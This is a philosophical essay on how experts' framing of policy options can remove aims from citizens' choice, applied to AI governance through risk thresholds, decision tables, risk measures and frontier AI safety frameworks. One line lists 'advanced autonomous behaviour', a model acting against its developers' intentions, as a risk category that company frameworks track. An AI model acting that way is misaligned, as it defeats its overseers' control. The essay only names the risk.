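# How experts' framing of policy options can set the aims of AI governance

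## The proposal that citizens set aims and experts find means

Many public decisions depend on specialised knowledge, such as where to set interest rates, which drugs to license and how to contain an epidemic. Artificial intelligence has added others, including how to test a powerful AI model and how much risk to accept from it. Political philosophers have long asked how people who lack such knowledge can still govern themselves. One answer is that citizens should choose the aims of policy and experts should find the means. On this view, the aims include both the things a society wants for their own sake and how much of one it would give up to get more of another. The means deserve support only so far as they serve those aims.

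Before citizens can choose, though, someone has to draw up the options, choose how to measure harm, set the limits and word the question. This work is framing, whether or not the person doing it means to influence anyone. Critics of the division of labour between citizens and experts object that the framer may settle in advance which aims citizens can choose. This matters for AI governance because the companies that build the most powerful models also write many of the rules for releasing them. The division of labour began as a response to an older worry about whether ordinary people are fit to judge technical policy at all.

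### The lay competence objection

The best-known version of that worry comes from the economist Anthony Downs's *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). A self-interested voter gains from studying policy only if her vote changes the result. Let p be the chance that it does, B the value to her of the better outcome, and c the cost of finding out which outcome is better. Studying is worthwhile only if p × B is larger than c. If the better outcome is worth $10,000 to her and her vote has a one in ten million chance of being decisive, her expected gain is a tenth of a cent, which is less than even a few minutes of her time is worth. Political scientists call her choice to stay uninformed rational ignorance.

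Surveys seem to bear Downs out. Thomas Christiano (2019), in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, notes that over some sixty years of polling between 30% and 60% of respondents have got basic questions about politics wrong. Guido Pincione and Fernando Tesón drew a harsher conclusion in 2006. Most Americans favour minimum wages and trade protection, which Pincione and Tesón take economics to have discredited, so they infer that democratic debate simply disregards the best available science. (Economists disagree about both policies a good deal more than this suggests, as Christiano points out.)

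Christiano, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, accepts much of the worry. Jason Brennan, a critic of democracy, credits him for this in *Values-Only Voting?*, a Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog post, and quotes him as writing that knowledge of means takes "an immense amount of social science". Christiano thinks citizens lack this knowledge because they have jobs, families and some claim to time off, not because they lack talent, and that a physicist is as much a layperson about economics as anyone else.

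Christiano rejects the inference that voters who know little cannot advance their interests. People get what they want from doctors and mechanics every day without being able to reproduce their reasoning. Similarly, a voter who answers a survey question wrongly may still advance her interests by following a good cue, so the question is whether her society supplies good cues. Christiano also cites the economic historian Gavin Wright, who found that Southern states restored resources to Black citizens and poor whites fairly soon after the Voting Rights Act of 1965 gave them back the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a related reply, that a process involving many people tends to be better informed about their interests.

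These replies are good where citizens can see what they are getting, as when a parent can tell whether a school has improved. The replies are weaker for a rare or novel danger, because nobody has the experience to judge whether the cue was a good one.

### Christiano's division of labour

Christiano first set out his proposal in *The Rule of the Many* (1996). In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015), he looks back on that book and describes two constraints on the role he sought for citizens. It had to leave them "essentially in the driver's seat", and it had to be something a person could do alongside work and family. His solution was that citizens determine the aims, which puts them in charge even if they don't know how to achieve those aims, and everyone else in the political system faithfully pursues them.

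*Rational Deliberation among Experts and Citizens* (Christiano 2012) gives the fullest account of how this could work. Christiano defines "basic aims" as all the values that people hold for their own sake, together with the trade-offs between them. Aims include goals, such as longer lives, and constraints on what the state may do to pursue them. The trade-offs are essential because a party that promises clean rivers and cheap electricity has not said what to do when the two conflict. Christiano therefore requires that citizens' choices be definite enough to guide policymaking. He also holds that citizens may not choose aims that conflict with the values on which democracy and basic liberal rights rest.

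One reason to have citizens set aims is that people come to understand values and their own interests largely through living, without special study. Setting aims also gives citizens most of the control there is to have. And a person's background influences her choice of aims far more than it influences a theory of, say, unemployment, so she has more to lose if others choose aims without taking her into account. Christiano adds that a society has no public standard for certifying moral experts. One person may well recognise that another is wiser about values, but people who disagree about values will also disagree about who is wise.

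Citizens usually choose among packages of aims that political parties have put together with help from interest groups and activists. They argue over these packages for years and then vote for representatives who support them. Since no package wins everyone over, legislators bargain until they have a majority, and they and administrators then turn the compromise into law and working policy. Landa and Pevnick (2019), however, doubt that representatives could simply pursue the ends citizens have chosen, and describe representative democracy as a relationship in which some people rule others.

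Christiano's proposal depends heavily on the supply of packages, and he says that the political system must produce an "adequately wide array" of them. He comes closest to giving a test of width when he hopes that parties and associations will together represent all sectors of society. He concedes that they do not do so in his own society.

Experts address whether a policy will achieve its aim, what else it will do, and which trade-offs the facts make unavoidable. For example, an economist can estimate how many jobs, if any, a higher minimum wage would eliminate, but citizens should decide whether better pay for some workers is worth losing that many jobs.

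Expert knowledge also filters what everyone else proposes. Experts rarely agree on the single best theory, but they often agree that certain theories are no good, and politicians may then choose only among the rest. A minister need not understand why the rejected theories failed, or even why her favourite is better than the remaining ones. Christiano calls policy-making "truth sensitive" so long as the policy fits one of the best theories available, whatever the minister's own reasoning.

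In Christiano's account, the filter removes theories and the policies that depend on them. Ivanković (2015), in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*, reads him as also letting experts filter out aims when scientific evidence counts against them. The difference matters because citizens can still aim for full employment if experts reject a bad theory of unemployment, but not if experts reject full employment itself as unrealistic.

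### What is supposed to keep experts faithful

Once citizens have chosen the aims, officials and experts may pursue aims of their own, or they may loyally pursue the citizens' aims but be mistaken about the means. Christiano relies on four mechanisms to contain both dangers.

Solidarity is the simplest basis for trusting experts. People who share a background or political outlook have some reason to advance each other's aims, so a party member can place some trust in her party's economists even if she cannot check their calculations.

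People who could not talk to each other directly can communicate through a chain of people whose understanding overlaps. Suppose P knows subjects a, b and c, Q knows b, c and d, R knows c, d and e, and S knows d, e and f. P and S have no subject in common, but P can explain some of a to Q using b and c, Q can pass part of it to R, and R can pass part of that to S. In practice, an economist explains a model to a policy analyst, the analyst explains it to a politician or a journalist, and the journalist explains it to readers. Information also travels back along the chain, since each person can notice when the specialist has misunderstood the circumstances. Some content is lost at every link. Christiano thinks the serious loss is of what a listener would need to choose between rival theories, and that complex statistical arguments are especially prone to it.

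Competition between parties gives people a motive to look for mistakes, because each party's experts want to show that no respectable theory supports the other side's policy. Those responsible for a mistake face sanctions when it is discovered. Colleagues shame the expert who erred, legislators stop consulting her, party members abandon the politician who relied on her, and voters can remove the whole government.

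This division of labor works better if the experts are diverse. Christiano worries that experts with one source of money and one social background will mistake their own outlook for science, so he wants many associations, rooted in different parts of society, to attract researchers and supply them with questions. Ordinary people also help, because their experience sometimes contradicts an accepted theory and prompts experts to revise it.

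Brennan thinks citizens would not know whether the experts' means were working. He compares Christiano's citizens to a yacht owner who names the destination and leaves the sailing to a captain. But the owner can see whether she has arrived in Bermuda or in Haiti. If voters elect a Full Employment Party and unemployment doubles, the party may have failed, or every other policy may have been worse. Brennan argues that to tell which, voters would need the social science that the proposal is supposed to let them do without.

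Prijić-Samaržija (2015) makes a friendlier version of the complaint in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*. She argues that even if the mechanisms are reliable, citizens who cannot tell that they are can only trust them blindly. She asks that citizens have evidence about the procedures and the people who run them, but not that they understand the science. Christiano changed his mind in response. He now holds that citizens need reasonable confidence that the system is pursuing their aims, and calls the model "incomplete" without it. He believes that the four mechanisms can also supply this confidence, since they give warning when a party relies on seriously deficient science.

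This partly answers Brennan. A voter does not have to work out what unemployment would have been under another government if she can learn that hardly any economist would defend what this one did. But this only helps her detect gross errors. When competent economists disagree about what would have happened otherwise, she still faces Brennan's problem.

### The framing objection

Solidarity, overlapping understanding, competition and sanctions help citizens to catch people who serve the chosen aims badly. They do much less for an aim that never reached citizens as something they could choose. The framing objection starts from this gap:

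1. Citizens can choose an aim only if at least one of the options before them expresses it.
2. On technical questions, experts draw up the options.
3. Whoever draws up the options can leave out every option that expresses a given aim, and need offer no reason against that aim.
4. Therefore, on technical questions, experts can remove an aim from citizens' choice without arguing against it.

If Christiano is right that citizens are in charge only so long as they choose the aims, then experts who use this power take charge, at least for the aim in question. The argument shows that experts can do this but leaves open how often they do. It does not require bad faith, since an honest analyst may drop an option because she has no data on it. Nor does it depend on lay ignorance, because citizens who perfectly understood every option they were given still could not choose one that was missing.

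Christiano would most naturally dispute premise 2, that experts draw up the options. In his account, political parties draw them up, experts advise on means after the aims are set, and any party that notices a neglected aim can win votes by adopting it.

How far this is true varies by field. Christensen, Holst and Molander (2022), in *Expertise, Policy-making and Democracy*, observe that experts may set a new agenda, shape how people conceive of a problem and define the solutions, and that politicians with no clear ideas of their own may easily go along. They say economists have pushed through changes in economic policy that were at odds with what politicians and interest groups originally wanted. But they also report that during the coronavirus pandemic the governments of Norway and Denmark chose stricter lockdowns than their expert authorities recommended. Politicians are therefore not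 always bound by the options experts give them. Premise 2 looks strongest where politicians come to a subject late and without settled views.

A voter can support a party that promises "safety first" without seeing a single worked-out policy, so someone might reject premise 1, that choosing an aim requires an option expressing it. But Christiano can't easily make this objection, because he requires aims to be determinate enough to guide policy. "Safety first" does not specify how many months of delay a drug regulator should accept for each death avoided. Most people would need to see some options and their drawbacks to form a view on that.

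Brennan makes the same point for a different purpose. Voters who must choose between protecting the environment and economic growth need to know something about the trade-offs, and that knowledge is social science. He concludes that citizens are not competent to choose aims either, adding that bias distorts people's thinking about values as much as about facts. One can accept that voters need this knowledge without accepting his conclusion. If people need experts to tell them what they would give up to pursue an aim, that is a reason to watch how experts describe the trade-offs, but hardly a reason to let experts choose the aim.

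Christiano comes closest to conceding Premise 3, that a framer can drop an aim without arguing against it. Replying to Ivanković, who had asked him to make room for experts in the design of choices, he agreed that framing can "threaten the heart of democratic decision making", particularly when people rely on shortcuts and are not paying close attention. His remedy is open argument between opponents, which reduces the opportunities for manipulation. He added that the matter needed much more elaboration than he had given it.

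The remedy works better against loaded descriptions than against missing options. Ivanković was mainly concerned with framing effects, in which people decide differently when the same options are described in different words. An opponent can counter a loaded description by offering another. A missing option is harder to correct, because an opponent must first notice that it is missing, want it, and have a way to put it before the public. Where the main parties agree, or all the relevant experts trained in the same few places, there may be no such opponent. Whether Christiano can resist the objection therefore depends on how wide the range of options is in a given field and who can add to it.

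### How the problem arises for AI

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have to decide when a model is too dangerous to release or even to keep training. They can state this limit in two ways.

A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. A hypothetical one might allow at most a one in 10,000 chance per year that a model contributes to a cyberattack costing over a billion dollars. A capability threshold limits what a model can do. For instance, once a model can write working attack software without help, the company must add safeguards or stop. Capabilities are easier to test than risks, because estimating a risk also requires estimating who would misuse the model, how often the safeguards would stop them, and how well their targets would defend themselves.

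The public usually sees these limits only after they are finished. The developer has the model first, chooses many of the tests and writes its own rule, often before anyone outside the company has used the model. Party platforms seldom go into such detail. When a regulator or a consultation takes up the question, the developer's rule is the obvious starting draft, and discussion tends to focus on the numbers in it.

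A hypothetical AI company sets a rule for any model that tests show can break into well-defended networks on its own. The company will release such a model only after its safeguards block 99% of the harmful requests in a standard test. It invites comments on whether the figure should be 95%, 99% or 99.9%.

Part of this is a proper job for experts. They can measure what share of requests the safeguards block, and estimate how many break-ins the unblocked requests would lead to. But how many break-ins to accept in return for giving network defenders a powerful tool is a trade-off between things people value for their own sake, which makes it an aim on Christiano's definition. The consultation at least lets people express a view on it indirectly, by asking for a higher or lower figure.

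A citizen might think that no private company should release such a tool to the general public, however well its safeguards score. Her aim is the kind of constraint that Christiano allows citizens to choose. Yet under all three answers, the model goes on sale once its safeguards reach the required figure. She can write to the company to object, but she cannot pick her aim from the list, and nobody has given her a reason against it. The company's engineers may never have thought about her view; they may have asked about percentages because those were what they could measure.

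Christiano's safeguards would help if the company's figure were wrong. If it claimed 99% and the true figure was 90%, an outside tester could find the error, a journalist could explain it and a legislator could demand an answer. If the figure is accurate but an option is missing, somebody would have to notice the omission and campaign for that option early enough to matter, and the company would need some reason to listen.

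## How to tell a factual limit from a choice of aims

People who draw up a list of policy options may omit one because nobody could carry it out, or because they disliked it, forgot it or had no room for it. Officials tend to use the same words in all of these cases. "Unrealistic" can mean that a policy is physically impossible or that the finance ministry would oppose it. A citizen who wants to know which they mean can start by breaking the decision into parts and identifying who supplied each one.

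### The parts of a decision

*Roles for scientists in policymaking* (Roussos 2023) uses a decision table, a basic tool of decision theory, to tell factual limits from choices of aims. The table has a row for each option and a column for each state of the world, meaning a way things might turn out that affects the result. Each cell holds the outcome of that option in that state. The decision-maker gives each state a probability and each outcome a value. In the standard theory, she then multiplies each value in a row by the probability of its state, adds up the products and picks the option with the highest total.

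Roussos points out that scientists help with every part of the decision table, not only the states and their probabilities. They help to say what the decision is about, propose options and work out what would follow from each. He does not think they should judge how good the outcomes are, but they answer questions that people need answered before they can judge. Philosophers have written much less about these contributions than about inductive risk (the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim), in line with a common view that scientists should supply the states and probabilities and leave the rest to politicians.

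An adviser is hard to confine to one part of a decision because the parts depend on each other. Roussos imagines an official planning new flood defences for London. She can't list sensible barriers until scientists estimate how far the sea will rise. Once she considers a barrier that can cope with a rise of 70 cm, she needs new estimates that separate rises above 70 cm from those below it. The scientists she asked about sea levels are then also helping to design her options.

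Something similar could easily happen with AI. Suppose a company has built a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and a minister must decide who may buy it. A security engineer draws up this table for her, with values from 0 for the worst outcome to 100 for the best:

| Option | Safeguards hold (90%) | Criminals get around the safeguards (10%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell to anyone | All firms can find and fix their flaws (100) | All firms can fix their flaws, but criminals shut down several hospitals (0) | 90 |
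| Sell only to vetted security firms | Large firms fix their flaws, small firms wait (80) | Large firms fix their flaws, and criminals shut down some small firms (60) | 78 |

Selling to anyone scores higher. The engineer's training is most relevant to the 10% figure, which would have to rise above 25% for the other option to score higher. The minister could also reverse the result by changing a value. If she thought the hospital shutdowns were far worse and scored them at −200, the score for selling to anyone would drop to 70, though nothing about the model or the criminals had changed. The engineer may have taken his values from estimates of lost income without noticing that he was judging what matters.

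He also chose the columns and the rows. Both columns concern the safeguards, so the minister will not think about what happens if someone steals the model. Neither row, whatever its total, would suit a citizen who wants a public agency to run such a tool and no private company to sell it.

What goes into a table depends a good deal on who helps make it. Roussos notes that the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advised the British government on Covid-19, consisted almost entirely of epidemiologists, doctors and biomedical scientists. At first its advice dealt only with harm to physical health. Similarly, water scientists who present a flood as a danger to a village may overlook the farmers whose fields would take the diverted water.

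### A test for a removed aim

Roussos's table and Christiano's requirement that citizens choose the aims can together form a test for any menu of policy options. Neither Roussos nor Christiano proposes this test, and it is not established.

1. Name a reasonable aim that no option on the menu serves.
2. Find out whether it is missing because nobody could achieve it or because someone left it out.
3. If someone left it out, check whether they disclosed this as a choice of aims and gave a reason.
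4. Check whether citizens could put it back in time to affect the decision.

For this purpose, an aim is reasonable if it meets Christiano's conditions (it is definite and compatible with democracy and basic rights) and a fair number of people hold it or plausibly would. Without the last condition, a framer would need a row for every aim that met Christiano's conditions, even if almost nobody held it.

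An aim can be missing from a set of policy options without anyone having done wrong. Decision theorists distinguish a "grand-world" problem, which includes every option and every consequence, from the "small-world" problems that people can handle. Roussos says policymakers always end up with a small world, so somebody always leaves something out. How they do it matters. Someone who leaves out an achievable aim without disclosing the choice has removed it covertly, even if they meant no harm. Announcing the omission is honest, but it still takes the choice away from citizens if nobody can reverse it.

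Step 2 is the hard one because people call a policy infeasible for different reasons. It helps to ask what would have to change for the aim to become achievable. If a law of nature would have to change, or someone would have to invent something that nobody knows how to make, the limit is factual. If people would have to spend more, wait longer or give something up, citizens should decide whether the aim is worth it. If other people would have to cooperate, the claim is a forecast of their behaviour, which might be wrong and might change. Roussos gives the example of an adviser who drops a new technology because she assumes that the government will not pay for it.

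Roussos's main case shows how these reasons get mixed. In February 2020 SAGE discussed restricting international travel and movement within Britain, measures it called "draconian" in its minutes. The committee left them out of early consideration, though the government had imposed a lockdown by late March. Part of the committee's reason was a prediction that the British would not tolerate the measures, which would therefore fail. That prediction was a factual claim, although doctors and epidemiologists were not obviously the right people to assess it. Whether the measures were acceptable in a free country was not a scientific question.

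This doesn't prove that the prediction was wrong, since people who would have resisted a lockdown in early February may have accepted one after weeks of alarming news. Roussos suspects, without direct evidence, that the scientists recoiled from China's actions in Wuhan and mistook their moral reaction for a judgement about feasibility. But the committee fails the test even if he is wrong about its motives. Stopping the virus early by severely restricting liberty was a reasonable aim, the committee dropped it partly because of a value judgement, and ministers could not weigh an option that their advisers had already set aside.

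### Three statements about AI

People who defend an AI policy often use short statements that sound like facts, such as "zero risk is impossible". Taken literally, this is true and a proper thing for an expert to say, because every option carries some risk. Selling the flaw-finding model does, and so does withholding it, since firms would then miss flaws that criminals might find first.

Few people who ask for zero risk want all risk eliminated. One may want the company to add no risk, which it can achieve by not selling the model. Another may want nobody exposed to a serious risk without having had a say. Both aims are achievable, though each requires giving something up. The impossibility of zero risk is not an argument against either aim, and it doesn't support any particular level of risk. A speaker who moves from "zero risk is impossible" to "so one in 10,000 is acceptable" has assumed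 an aim without stating it.

The claim that "only added risk counts" is a value judgement because of the word "counts". "Added risk" here means marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a baseline such as existing tools. The idea has some merit. Anyone choosing between two options should care about how they differ, and a company deciding on a single release can affect only what that release changes.

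A regulator can change what every company does, so she can aim to keep total risk below a ceiling. Someone else may hold that a company should answer for the harm its product does even if a rival's product would have done the same harm. Both aims are possible, so if a policy counts only added risk, somebody chose to leave them out. Publishing the policy's formula is not enough to disclose that choice, because a reader can understand the formula without realising that it rules out a ceiling.

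"We cannot pause because rivals will not" combines two forecasts with a value judgment. The speaker forecasts that rivals will carry on if her company stops, and that the pause would then do little good or leave the world worse off. She judges that this result is bad enough to outweigh the reasons for pausing, so by "cannot" she means that a pause is not worth it. Two people could agree that rivals are 95% likely to carry on and still disagree about whether to pause, because one of them thinks it wrong to help build something so dangerous, whatever others do. A lone pause fully achieves that person's aim. If the aim is to slow the whole field, a lone pause may well fail, but this is a reason to look for an option that binds the rivals too.

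Where rivals' behavior goes in the table depends on who is deciding. A single company has to treat it largely as a state of the world, so it goes in a column. Governments that can regulate or negotiate with all the companies can partly choose it, so for them it also belongs in the rows. A minister who accepts the company's statement as it stands is treating one of her own options as something she can't influence. Roussos describes the same contrast in climate policy, where people who adapt to warming take some of it as given, while people who cut emissions try to limit it.

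### Weber and Habermas on experts and aims

The test relies on separating facts from values, at least well enough to sort such statements. The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic defence of this separation in *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy* (1904). He thought that scientists could say a good deal about aims without choosing them. They can work out whether the available means would achieve an aim, and so whether it makes sense to pursue it at present. They can estimate what else people value that they would lose by pursuing it. They can show someone that her aims are inconsistent, or that by doing nothing she also favours some values over others. But an empirical science, he wrote, "cannot tell anyone what he should do", and the person who has to act must weigh the values involved.

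Weber added that a compromise is no more scientific than the extremes. A company that asks the public to choose between 95%, 99% and 99.9% therefore can't call 99% the scientific choice because it is in the middle. He also warned that some questions only look technical. People may agree that factories need inspectors and argue only about how to organise them, but he thought that on larger questions of social policy they disagree about the aims too.

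Weber himself came close to raising the framing objection. Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Ausbruch aus dem stahlharten Gehäuse der Hörigkeit* (roughly, "Breaking out of the iron cage of bondage"), describe his fear that officials and their experts would present decisions as having no alternative, until parliaments could no longer identify one. On their reading, he wanted scientists to keep to facts so that laypeople would retain some room to decide. This limits what experts may claim, but it doesn't stop them from leaving options out. The security engineer could have reported only facts about his two rows and still omitted the third.

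In 1963 the philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished three ways science and politics can work together. In the decisionist model, usually attributed to Weber, politicians set the aims and experts look for the means. In the technocratic model, experts in effect decide both, and politicians carry out their decisions. In the pragmatist model, the two sides work out aims and means together, with neither in charge.

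Edenhofer and Kowarsch find faults in all three models. Technocracy presupposes that everyone shares the experts' values, but even the experts don't all share the same values. The pragmatist model, as its supporters usually present it, does not make clear who is responsible for what or how to handle conflicts of value. Decisionism, they argue, leaves no room to reconsider an aim. For example, governments agreed to limit global warming to 2°C and asked scientists how to do it. The scientists found that it would probably take a great deal of energy from crops and wood, which could threaten forests and raise food prices. Someone who wanted the limit to protect nature and the poor now has a reason to reconsider it, or at least how to reach it. Edenhofer and Kowarsch think that under decisionism the experts could only look for other means.

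This is fair to the model but less fair to Weber, who expected people to weigh an aim against the side effects of achieving it. Hammersley (2017) argues more generally that most objections to Weber's position rest on misconceptions. Weber and his critics still disagree about whether reasoning can settle the choice of an aim once the consequences are known. Weber thought the final choice lay with a person's conscience, whereas Edenhofer and Kowarsch think people can argue rationally about even the most basic aims.

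Sager (2007), in *Habermas' Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance*, surveyed the Swiss cantons about their policies on preventing alcohol abuse and found the best overall results where administrators dominated and had strong ties to scientists. But Sager judged the cantons by the design of their policies and the services they delivered, so a canton could do well while pursuing aims that its citizens had never chosen.

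### When experts change people's aims by informing them

The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) provides the best reply to the test. If people are right to revise their aims when they learn what the means involve, they may be right to give up an aim after hearing from experts. Treating every such change as a loss of control would leave no room for citizens to learn.

Dewey thought that aims depend on beliefs about means from the start. Dewey (1964) describes an aim as an idea of final consequences, which a person should form by considering the means most likely to bring them about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* illustrates his view with a woman who loves ice cream but discovers that it gives her stomach aches. She considers giving it up, taking pills or switching to a lactose-free kind, imagines what each would be like, and comes to want the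 lactose-free kind, so her aim itself has changed. For Dewey, a value judgement is partly a prediction that a person will value the results of acting in a certain way, so experience can show her that it was mistaken.

One can accept this without accepting everything Dewey said about means and ends. He doubted that valuing a thing for its own sake differs deeply from valuing it for what it leads to. If he was right, Christiano's division of labour faces a problem no matter who chooses the options. The reply to the test needs only the weaker claim that people often have good reason to change their aims when they see what they would have to give up to achieve them.

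The ice cream example also suggests how to tell learning from usurpation. The woman's doctor may tell her what causes her stomach aches, but she weighs the alternatives by her own likes and dislikes. If she decides that ice cream is worth a stomach ache, she can keep eating it. If the doctor quietly had the shop stop selling ice cream, she might end up with the same diet as if she had chosen to give it up, but she wouldn't have learned anything from him.

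Suppose an expert tells the citizen who thinks no company should sell the flaw-finding model that criminals already have similar tools and that hospitals can't keep up without this one. If the expert leaves her option in the table with this drawback written beside it, she may drop her aim because she cares about hospitals, or she may keep it and choose that option. If he deletes the option because he thinks no sensible person would choose it, he has weighed the aims for her, even if he has the same facts in both cases and is right about what she would have decided.

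An expert who expects informed citizens to reject an option should generally still include it. Little is lost if they do reject it, and if he deleted it he would never find out that he was wrong. He has a better case for leaving options out when there are dozens of them and the minister has only an afternoon, but he should then at least list what he cut and why, so that somebody can object.

Keeping the option in the table is not always enough, because an expert can still steer people by describing the drawbacks of the options he dislikes in detail and passing quickly over those of his favourite. Edenhofer and Kowarsch want scientists to act as mapmakers, who show several routes with the costs, risks and benefits of each and mark the areas nobody has explored. A citizen can check for this bias without understanding the science, by seeing whether the expert lists any drawbacks for the option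 he prefers.

Brown (2013), in *The Democratic Control of the Scientific Control of Politics*, goes further and would put experts in charge of much of policymaking. Following Dewey, he treats policy as an inquiry that begins with a public problem and returns to earlier steps when later ones go badly. The value judgements that experts make along the way must be open to public input and oversight. Where the public can't usefully take part, he wants experts to act as its representatives and state their values openly. This fallback works least well when experts have removed an aim from consideration, because they can't declare a judgement they don't know they have made. If Roussos is right about the SAGE scientists, they would have sincerely reported that they were assessing feasibility.

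Dewey's account also works less well for dangers that can't be undone. He thought that people test an aim by acting on it and seeing whether they value what happens. The ice cream eater can change her mind next week, but a government that lets a company sell a dangerous model may not be able to recall every copy, and any lesson from a catastrophe would come too late for the people it harmed. In such cases citizens must revise their aims based on predictions, so they depend heavily on whoever decides which consequences to predict.

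## Checking which harms are counted and how they are measured

An analyst who predicts a policy's effects has to decide which harms to count and how to measure them. The quantity used, such as expected deaths per year, is called the risk measure. Two honest analysts with the same data can rank the same policies in opposite orders because they chose different risk measures. Yet the choice looks like a technical detail, and people seldom vote on it.

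### Deaths per ton and deaths per miner

Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in *Science, Values, and Risk*, use coal mining to show that the choice of measure can change whether a risk appears to have risen or fallen. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths per ton of coal fell sharply, while accidental deaths per worker rose slightly.

Deaths per ton can fall while deaths per miner rise, because deaths per ton equal deaths per miner divided by tons per miner. Suppose 10,000 miners dig 10 million tons a year and 20 of them die. The owners then buy better machines that let 5,000 miners dig the same amount, and 11 die a year. Deaths per million tons have fallen from 2 to 1.1, while deaths per thousand miners have risen from 2 to 2.2.

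Kunreuther and Slovic say that deaths per ton suits someone who takes a national view and needs a certain amount of coal, whereas a labour leader may care more about deaths per thousand workers. The first measure reflects the aim of getting the coal with as few deaths as possible, and the second reflects the aim that nobody should have to face more danger to earn a living. A government that looked only at deaths per ton would count the new machines as a success. It might never ask whether the remaining miners needed more protection, and so drop the labour leader's aim without considering it.

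Both measures cover only accidents, so they leave out a miner who dies of lung disease twenty years after leaving the pit and a neighbour who dies from breathing coal smoke. The government and the union could argue for years about which measure is right without mentioning these people.

Facts alone can't settle whether to measure accidental mining deaths per ton or per miner. But once people have agreed to count deaths per ton, an analyst who reports 1.1 when the true figure is 3 has made a factual mistake. One can therefore accept that choosing a measure takes more than facts without going as far as Kunreuther and Slovic, who conclude that although dangers are real, there is no such thing as "real risk" or "objective risk".

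### Expected deaths and the chance of a catastrophe

Rare accidents of different sizes raise a further choice. Suppose a government must choose between two policies for a dangerous technology:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident each year | 1% | 0.01% |
| Deaths if it happens | 200 | 10,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 2 | 1 |
| Chance each year of an accident that kills over 1,000 | 0% | 0.01% |

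Over a century, policy A has a 63% chance of causing at least one accident. Policy B would probably kill nobody, but it has about a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people. Policy B is safer when measured by expected deaths, which are the chance of an accident multiplied by the number of people it would kill, but policy A is safer when measured by the chance of an accident that kills over 1,000 people.

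Someone who uses expected deaths wants to save as many lives as possible on average, and counts each death the same no matter how many other people die that day. This has strong appeal because choosing A means accepting one more death a year on average, and that person's life is worth as much as anyone else's.

Someone who wants above all to avoid catastrophes may think that losing 10,000 people in one accident could destroy a town or bring down a government, while fifty accidents that killed 200 people each would not. An analyst could meet part of her concern by counting more consequences, such as patients who die because the hospitals are full. But if she values the survival of the town for its own sake, no count of deaths will include everything she cares about.

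B's accident is 100 times less likely than A's but kills 50 times as many people, so she should choose A only if she thinks 10,000 deaths at once are more than 100 times as bad as 200. An analyst who reports expected deaths has decided that they are 50 times as bad. Christiano leaves this kind of trade-off to citizens.

An analyst who measures the chance of a large accident must also define "large". If he sets the threshold at 100 deaths instead of 1,000, the chance is 1% for A and 0.01% for B, and B becomes the safer policy on both measures.

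Kunreuther and Slovic report that experts usually treat risk as expected deaths per year, while laypeople also consider whether a danger could be catastrophic, whether they can control it, whether it is fairly shared and how it might affect future generations. Kunreuther and Slovic ask whether 50 deaths in separate car accidents are equivalent to 50 deaths in one plane crash. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, add that a single figure combining how likely a harm is with how bad it is will not satisfy people who want to consider different kinds of death separately, perhaps because they think some people deserve special protection.

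Critics reply that much of the public's concern is mistaken. Kunreuther and Slovic describe a proposal by Stephen Breyer, a US Supreme Court justice, who blamed excessive regulation largely on public misperception of risk and wanted a small group of civil servants to make risk policy uniform and rational. His concern is fair when people get probabilities wrong. If a voter prefers policy A because she wrongly thinks B's accident happens every ten years, an expert should correct her. But if she knows that the chance is 0.01% and still prefers A, the expert has no mistake to correct. To make policy uniform, Breyer's officials would have to use the same measure of harm throughout, so they would be choosing her aims as well as correcting her facts.

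### Which harms AI companies put on their lists

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the planning stage of risk management determines which impacts people emphasise, how they measure success and how they decide what risk is acceptable. International standards also define risk differently. One general standard defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so anyone who follows it must first say whose objectives matter. A safety standard, which Ziosi and colleagues prefer for frontier AI, defines risk as the probability and severity of harm to people.

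Most leading AI companies publish a framework, a document that describes how they will identify and manage the most severe risks from their models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, surveyed its members' frameworks and found growing agreement on three areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
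- advanced cyberattacks
- advanced autonomous behaviour, such as a model that acts against its developers' intentions or rapidly improves itself

Each member covers at least two of them. The Forum says frameworks are most useful for risks where the model makes the danger worse than existing tools do, the harm is severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to it, and it is liable to happen suddenly or be impossible to undo.

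There are good reasons to keep the list short. A company can study three dangers closely, write tests for each and commit in advance to stop if a model exceeds a set limit, but it could hardly do this for every way a general-purpose model might hurt someone. The Forum adds that many developers have other policies for other risks, so a harm missing from the framework may still get attention. It also says that countries generally agree about these extreme risks, whereas culture may shape how people see other risks. By sticking to harms that nearly everyone wants to prevent, a company avoids imposing its own contested values on the public.

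The last argument is weaker than it looks, because everyone may agree that a biological attack would be terrible without agreeing that it deserves a company's strictest rules while political manipulation gets ordinary ones. The company has to rank the two harms, and leaving political manipulation, the contested one, off the list ranks it lower.

Maynard (2026), in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, gives the most detailed criticism of these lists. He compared the safety documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta chose to write between 2023 and 2026 with the documents they wrote to comply with regulations. An orphan risk is one that matters to society but that nobody's safety programme properly looks after. (Maynard wrote the paper by reworking a draft he had produced with Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic.)

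Maynard's main example is persuasion. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked four dangers and graded each from low to critical. One was that people would use its models to change others' beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion because it did not fit a framework for severe harms, which the company now defined as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. Maynard accepts that these measures were real but points out that they came with no published thresholds and no commitment to act if a model crossed one.

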